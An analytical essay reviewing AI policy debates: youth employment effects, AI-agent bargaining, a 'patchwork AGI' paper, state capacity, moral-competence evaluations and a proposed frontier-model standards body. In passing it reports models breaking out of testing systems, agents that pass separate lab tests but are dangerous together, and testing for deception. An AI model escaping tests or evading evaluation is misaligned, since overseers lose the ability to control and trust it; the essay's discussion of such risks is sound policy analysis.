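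A large effect on young people's employment can be hard to see in total employment figures. If young people made up a tenth of the workforce in an occupation exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce its total employment by only about 2%. Hiring may also fall long before employers dismiss anyone.

Manyika doubts that AI is the main cause. Discussing "Canaries in the Coal Mine", an earlier paper by the same Stanford team, he said that the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before most companies used it. He blamed monetary conditions and the aftermath of the pandemic. The French decline starts at about the same time, so his objection applies there too. His argument is a good objection to the claim that AI started the decline, but a less convincing explanation for a gap that was still 19% almost four years later, when AI could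 do much more of junior staff's work and many more companies were using it.

The data also don't quite fit Imas's prediction that AI will probably affect wages before employment. Among young workers, the clearest signs of an effect so far are in employment and hiring, though the prediction is about the whole economy and may still prove right.

Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, suggests how AI could replace junior workers first. He believes about ten people with today's AI could do most of what a staff of around 35 did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He worries about what this means for people who learn by doing such work. Furman offers almost no data, and many of his former colleagues disliked an earlier version of the claim. But experienced staff all start as beginners somewhere, and an employer can save money by not hiring beginners while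 still needing experienced staff.

This is a problem for some of the policies Manyika favours. He thinks the United States did far too little for the roughly four million workers whose jobs were affected by competition from China. He wants better training, transition support and wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Wage insurance would not help a graduate who has never had a job. A negative income tax would give that graduate some income, but not the experience of a first job.

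## How do its authors think advanced AI should be governed?

Negative income taxes and wage insurance both need a capable government to run them. Séb Krier, who leads Google DeepMind's Frontier Policy Development team and writes about AGI in a personal capacity, would rather governments made fewer decisions. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he proposes that people settle many of their conflicts through AI agents that bargain for them. The essay appeared in the newsletter in September 2025, according to AI Native Playbook's *The Future*. It was also a guest post for the Cosmos Institute.

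### Bargaining instead of rules

Krier starts from Coase's point about the cost of bargaining. A delivery company can't negotiate with everyone who breathes its fumes, so a council either bans trucks from a street or lets them all in. Both rules ignore things that only the residents know, such as which child has asthma. Under Krier's alternative, your AI agent has this information and broadcasts a price for driving a diesel truck down your street. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. Suppose the short cut saves the company £3 (an invented figure). If you and your neighbours ask for £2 in total, the company pays and the truck drives through, but if you ask for £5, the truck takes the detour. A neighbour in labour would pay nothing to drive to hospital.

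When a developer wants to build on a street, Krier would have each homeowner privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn the answers into a single offer. Some people would demand absurd sums. He argues that they wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because everyone receives the same price and a high demand might prevent the deal. That isn't quite right, because if every owner has to agree, the most demanding one sets the price and can gain by asking for more. His other two safeguards matter more. Owners would pay tax on whatever value they claimed, so someone who valued a house at $10 million to block a development would be taxed on that amount. A group that blocked a project would also have to compensate the people who lost money as a result, such as people whose rents rose.

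The larger weakness is inequality. Krier imagines 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and demanding millions from a polluting factory. Even organised this way, poor people would tend to accept less than rich people for the same smoke, so factories would still have a reason to choose poor districts. Krier would settle some questions by equal votes instead of money, but somebody has to decide which ones. His own example shows how hard that is, because he lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes and then describes a developer buying it.

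Krier would keep the state, but *Séb Krier*, an anonymous profile that appears to be machine-written, quotes him as saying its role would change from "central planner" to "framework guarantor". The state would presumably still have to decide who owes whom, since the truck only pays if residents have a right to clean air. The profile also quotes a line from his 2025 essay "Maintaining Agency and Control", in which he distinguishes between achieving AI capabilities and deploying them in ways that transform society.

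### One AGI or many?

Krier's dislike of central control stems largely from how he pictures AGI. He expects it to be something like an economy. If it resembled a weapon of mass destruction, he writes, a central authority would seem the obvious answer. Because running a very general model for every task would cost too much, he expects developers to compress general models into cheaper, specialised ones, and people to use a great variety of agents, services and robots. In a post on X reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he compared AI to a stock market and rejected the idea that it is "a Sand God" or a separate species. He was more tentative in an earlier post, also quoted by New Savanna, where he called AI systems with their own goals "not impossible" and said he used to have more sympathy for that view.

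A world of many agents is not necessarily safer. Krier, Jacobs and three co-authors wrote a paper on "patchwork AGI", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025). They suggest that general intelligence might first emerge from a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent is an AGI. One agent might find flaws in software, another write code and a third spend money. A laboratory could test each agent separately, find nothing alarming, and miss what they could do together.

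Krier also thinks that alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, has gone better than expected, according to the description of his *Justified Posteriors* podcast interview, *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*. That view became harder to defend in July 2026. On *Scaling Laws*, host Kevin Frazier described models breaking out of their testing systems and said that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had made loss of control headline news.

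### The narrow corridor

Krier gives the state a larger role in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), a paper he published outside the newsletter with Justin Bullock of Texas A&M University and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The paper borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free country needs a state strong enough to keep order and provide services, and a society strong enough to restrain it. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak is an "absent Leviathan".

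The corridor is narrow because both the state and society keep trying to gain power, and new technology can shift the balance between them. Industrialisation, for example, made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social security and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to require changes on a similar scale. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

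They describe three ways AGI could push a society out of the corridor, one of which is by changing the decisions officials make. American tax authorities audit many low-income claimants of a particular tax credit, partly because those returns are simple enough for crude software to check. Better AI could take account of people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But easier monitoring could also lead to "perfect enforcement" of laws, including some that are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. In 2022 the American road safety regulator recalled Tesla's self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs, as it had learned to do from human drivers. A police officer can overlook a rolling stop at an empty junction, but software makes every one visible to the regulator.

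AGI could also change the structure of government if agencies replace officials who use their own judgement with a central system that makes most of the decisions. Nobody can punish such a system as they would a person, and a model that many agencies share could repeat the same mistake in all of them. Even an AGI that did exactly as it was told would be dangerous, because a few people could use it to control the whole government. Today they would need thousands of officials to carry out their orders, and some of those officials may refuse.

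The remaining channel is democratic feedback. Researchers are experimenting with "digital twins", models of individual citizens that could vote or comment for them. Bullock and colleagues suggest that a twin that represented your interests accurately in 99% of cases would be a reasonable proxy when you lacked time or knowledge. But in a country of 50 million voters, a 1% error rate would mean 500,000 wrong votes on each question, which could decide a close result if the errors leaned the same way. Bullock and colleagues also worry about accuracy and manipulation, and about whether people who delegate their votes lose something valuable.

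Society could leave the corridor on the other side if AGI spread faster among private groups than in government. People could use it to hide money behind complicated financial structures, manipulate elections or organise insurgencies. Billions of AI agents might do more than officials could follow.

Bullock and colleagues want privacy-enhancing technology, research into how models reach their decisions, and agencies that combine AI with human judgement. They also want governments to test new institutions locally, plan for several scenarios and update competition law. They cite Community Notes on X, which attaches corrections to posts, as one model for democratic reform. Its algorithm favours notes supported by people from different ends of the political spectrum, and anybody can inspect the code.

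Some of these remedies work against each other. Strong encryption protects people from a despotic state, but it also helps criminals evade a weak one. The authors suggest letting the authorities break privacy in defined circumstances, but they don't say which circumstances or who would approve it. They also don't say whether a despotic or a weak state is more likely, so a government that prepared for the wrong one could make the other worse. Companies may watch people closely too. In Krier's bargaining essay, a health insurer's agent studies what you eat and offers a lower premium if your agent discourages you from buying sugary food. He presents this as a voluntary deal, but someone who can't afford the full premium has little choice.

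### Crime, morality and messy tasks

The newsletter's recent issues are mostly about AI that people already use. "AI for Criminals", the interview with Ardi Janjeva, presents criminals as people who readily adopt new technology, most recently to sell drugs on the dark web, according to the excerpt on Reletter. On that view, AI is another tool for crime, and much of the response falls to the police and to companies that can spot misuse. Criminal use of AI is hard to measure because criminals don't report how they work. Britain's AI Security Institute analyses anonymised usage data for signs of misuse and has experts pose as criminals to see how much a model would help them.

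Julia Haas, one of the newsletter's listed authors, studies the question suggested by the title of "Good Under the Hood?" *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A medical chatbot might advise a patient well because it identified what mattered in the case, or because the case resembled many others in its training data. The difference would show only with an unusual patient, so good answers to familiar questions are a poor guide to how a model will behave in unfamiliar cases.

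Imitation is one of three problems that Haas and colleagues identify. Another is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of which aren't moral. The third is that companies deploy the same models to people around the world who disagree about morality. Haas and colleagues recommend combining adversarial tests, designed to make a model's apparent competence break down, with tests for positive evidence of competence.

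An experiment by Kilov and colleagues, described in MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, shows why both are necessary. On standard ethical scenarios from published datasets, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert humans on four of five measures of moral competence. The models lost their advantage when the researchers wrote new scenarios, hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details and removed moral language that might signal which facts mattered. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better, but the improvement would need to hold on unfamiliar cases.

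Researchers at Harvard's Ash Center found that models expressed anguish over moral dilemmas and then decided them very consistently, a pattern they called "shedding crocodile tears". Consistency alone doesn't show that a model lacks moral reasons, since a person with firm principles would also be consistent. The display of anguish is more worrying, because it may lead people to trust advice that involved less deliberation than it seemed to.

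The May 2026 edition of "Four Interesting AI Safety & Responsibility Papers" covered an initiative to test AI agents on "messy" real-world tasks, and the risks of a model from Kimi, a Chinese family of openly released models. Together with the other two posts, this suggests that the editors take seriously both misuse and the possibility that models will pass tests but fail in ordinary use. Three posts are too few to show whether they worry about these risks more than about losing control of AI.

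### Frontier models and other countries

None of the five issues that Reletter listed in June 2026 is mainly about agreements between governments. But the item on Kimi shows why such agreements matter, since no government can recall a model once a company has released it for anyone to download.

Frazier and Larter discussed international coordination after a US–China summit, Google DeepMind's partnerships with national governments, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Larter sits on the Forum's board, according to Ditchley's *Mr Owen Larter*, and his team helps governments adopt AI and works to shape regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. These jobs can conflict, because a government that depends on a company's models may hesitate to regulate it. In an interview with Gregory Allen, *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter*, Larter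 also explained how technical standards relate to laws such as the EU's AI Act.

Demis Hassabis wants the United States to create an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. He set out the proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July 2026 and the DeepMind Institute later republished. Industry would provide most of its funding. The body would set thresholds on a range of benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as frontier, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin.

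At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret ones so that laboratories could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the risks became serious enough.

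Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board. He called the government's recent treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants binding rules, but would give the power to block unsafe models to an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration.

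Hassabis's plan has two gaps. A review before release comes too late for a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, the kind of failure Frazier raised two weeks later. The plan also exempts models below the frontier, but if Krier and Jacobs's patchwork hypothesis is right, a group of exempt models could be as dangerous as one that needs approval.

Google's official position sounds more relaxed. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, told *Scaling Laws* that he wanted "light-touch" regulation to keep American technology in the lead. Walker cites global competition as a reason for light rules, while Hassabis complains that commercial and geopolitical competition has left too little time to understand the technology. They agree on the basic design, an industry-funded body under federal oversight. When Frazier asked whether large companies might use it to protect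 themselves, Walker replied that its designers should learn from similar organisations but didn't propose a specific safeguard.

Hassabis hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questioned why foreign companies would submit to American approval, and noted that China had called for a global organisation open to every country. Access to the American market is a strong incentive for companies that want to sell there but a weak one for developers that give their models away. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments could use these to compare tests or warn each other of accidents without China accepting an American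 regulator.

### Who gains from talk of AGI?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that these companies' talk of imminent AGI tilts policy debate in their favour. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, makes a similar argument about superintelligence in an essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*. He observes that the people who predict it most loudly are the ones building it, and argues that once we accept AGI as inevitable, we stop asking whether anyone should build it.

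Hassabis is open to this criticism. He writes that AGI is "probably only a few short years away" and proposes a body that the leading laboratories would mostly fund. They would also help develop its first tests, and he says that being designated a frontier laboratory would bring "significant prestige". Krier is vulnerable in another way, because he uses the prospect of AGI to argue that society may not need a centralised solution, and the agents that would replace it are products his employer could sell.

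Bullock and colleagues offer the best reply. They warn against confusing what AI can do with what people deploy. In their example, a tax department's model correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results. Their concerns about automated enforcement, unaccountable decisions and concentrated power already apply to software that governments use, so a government could act on them without believing any forecast about AGI. It could also adopt Hassabis's cybersecurity tests without believing one, but Krier's bargaining scheme depends much more on such a forecast because it needs agents that can reliably represent millions of people.

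This reply doesn't answer O'Sullivan's question about whether anyone should build AGI. Hassabis says he has always believed AGI would be hugely beneficial if built responsibly. Bullock and colleagues plan for the arrival of human-level AI, noting that leading researchers now ask when it will arrive more than whether it will.
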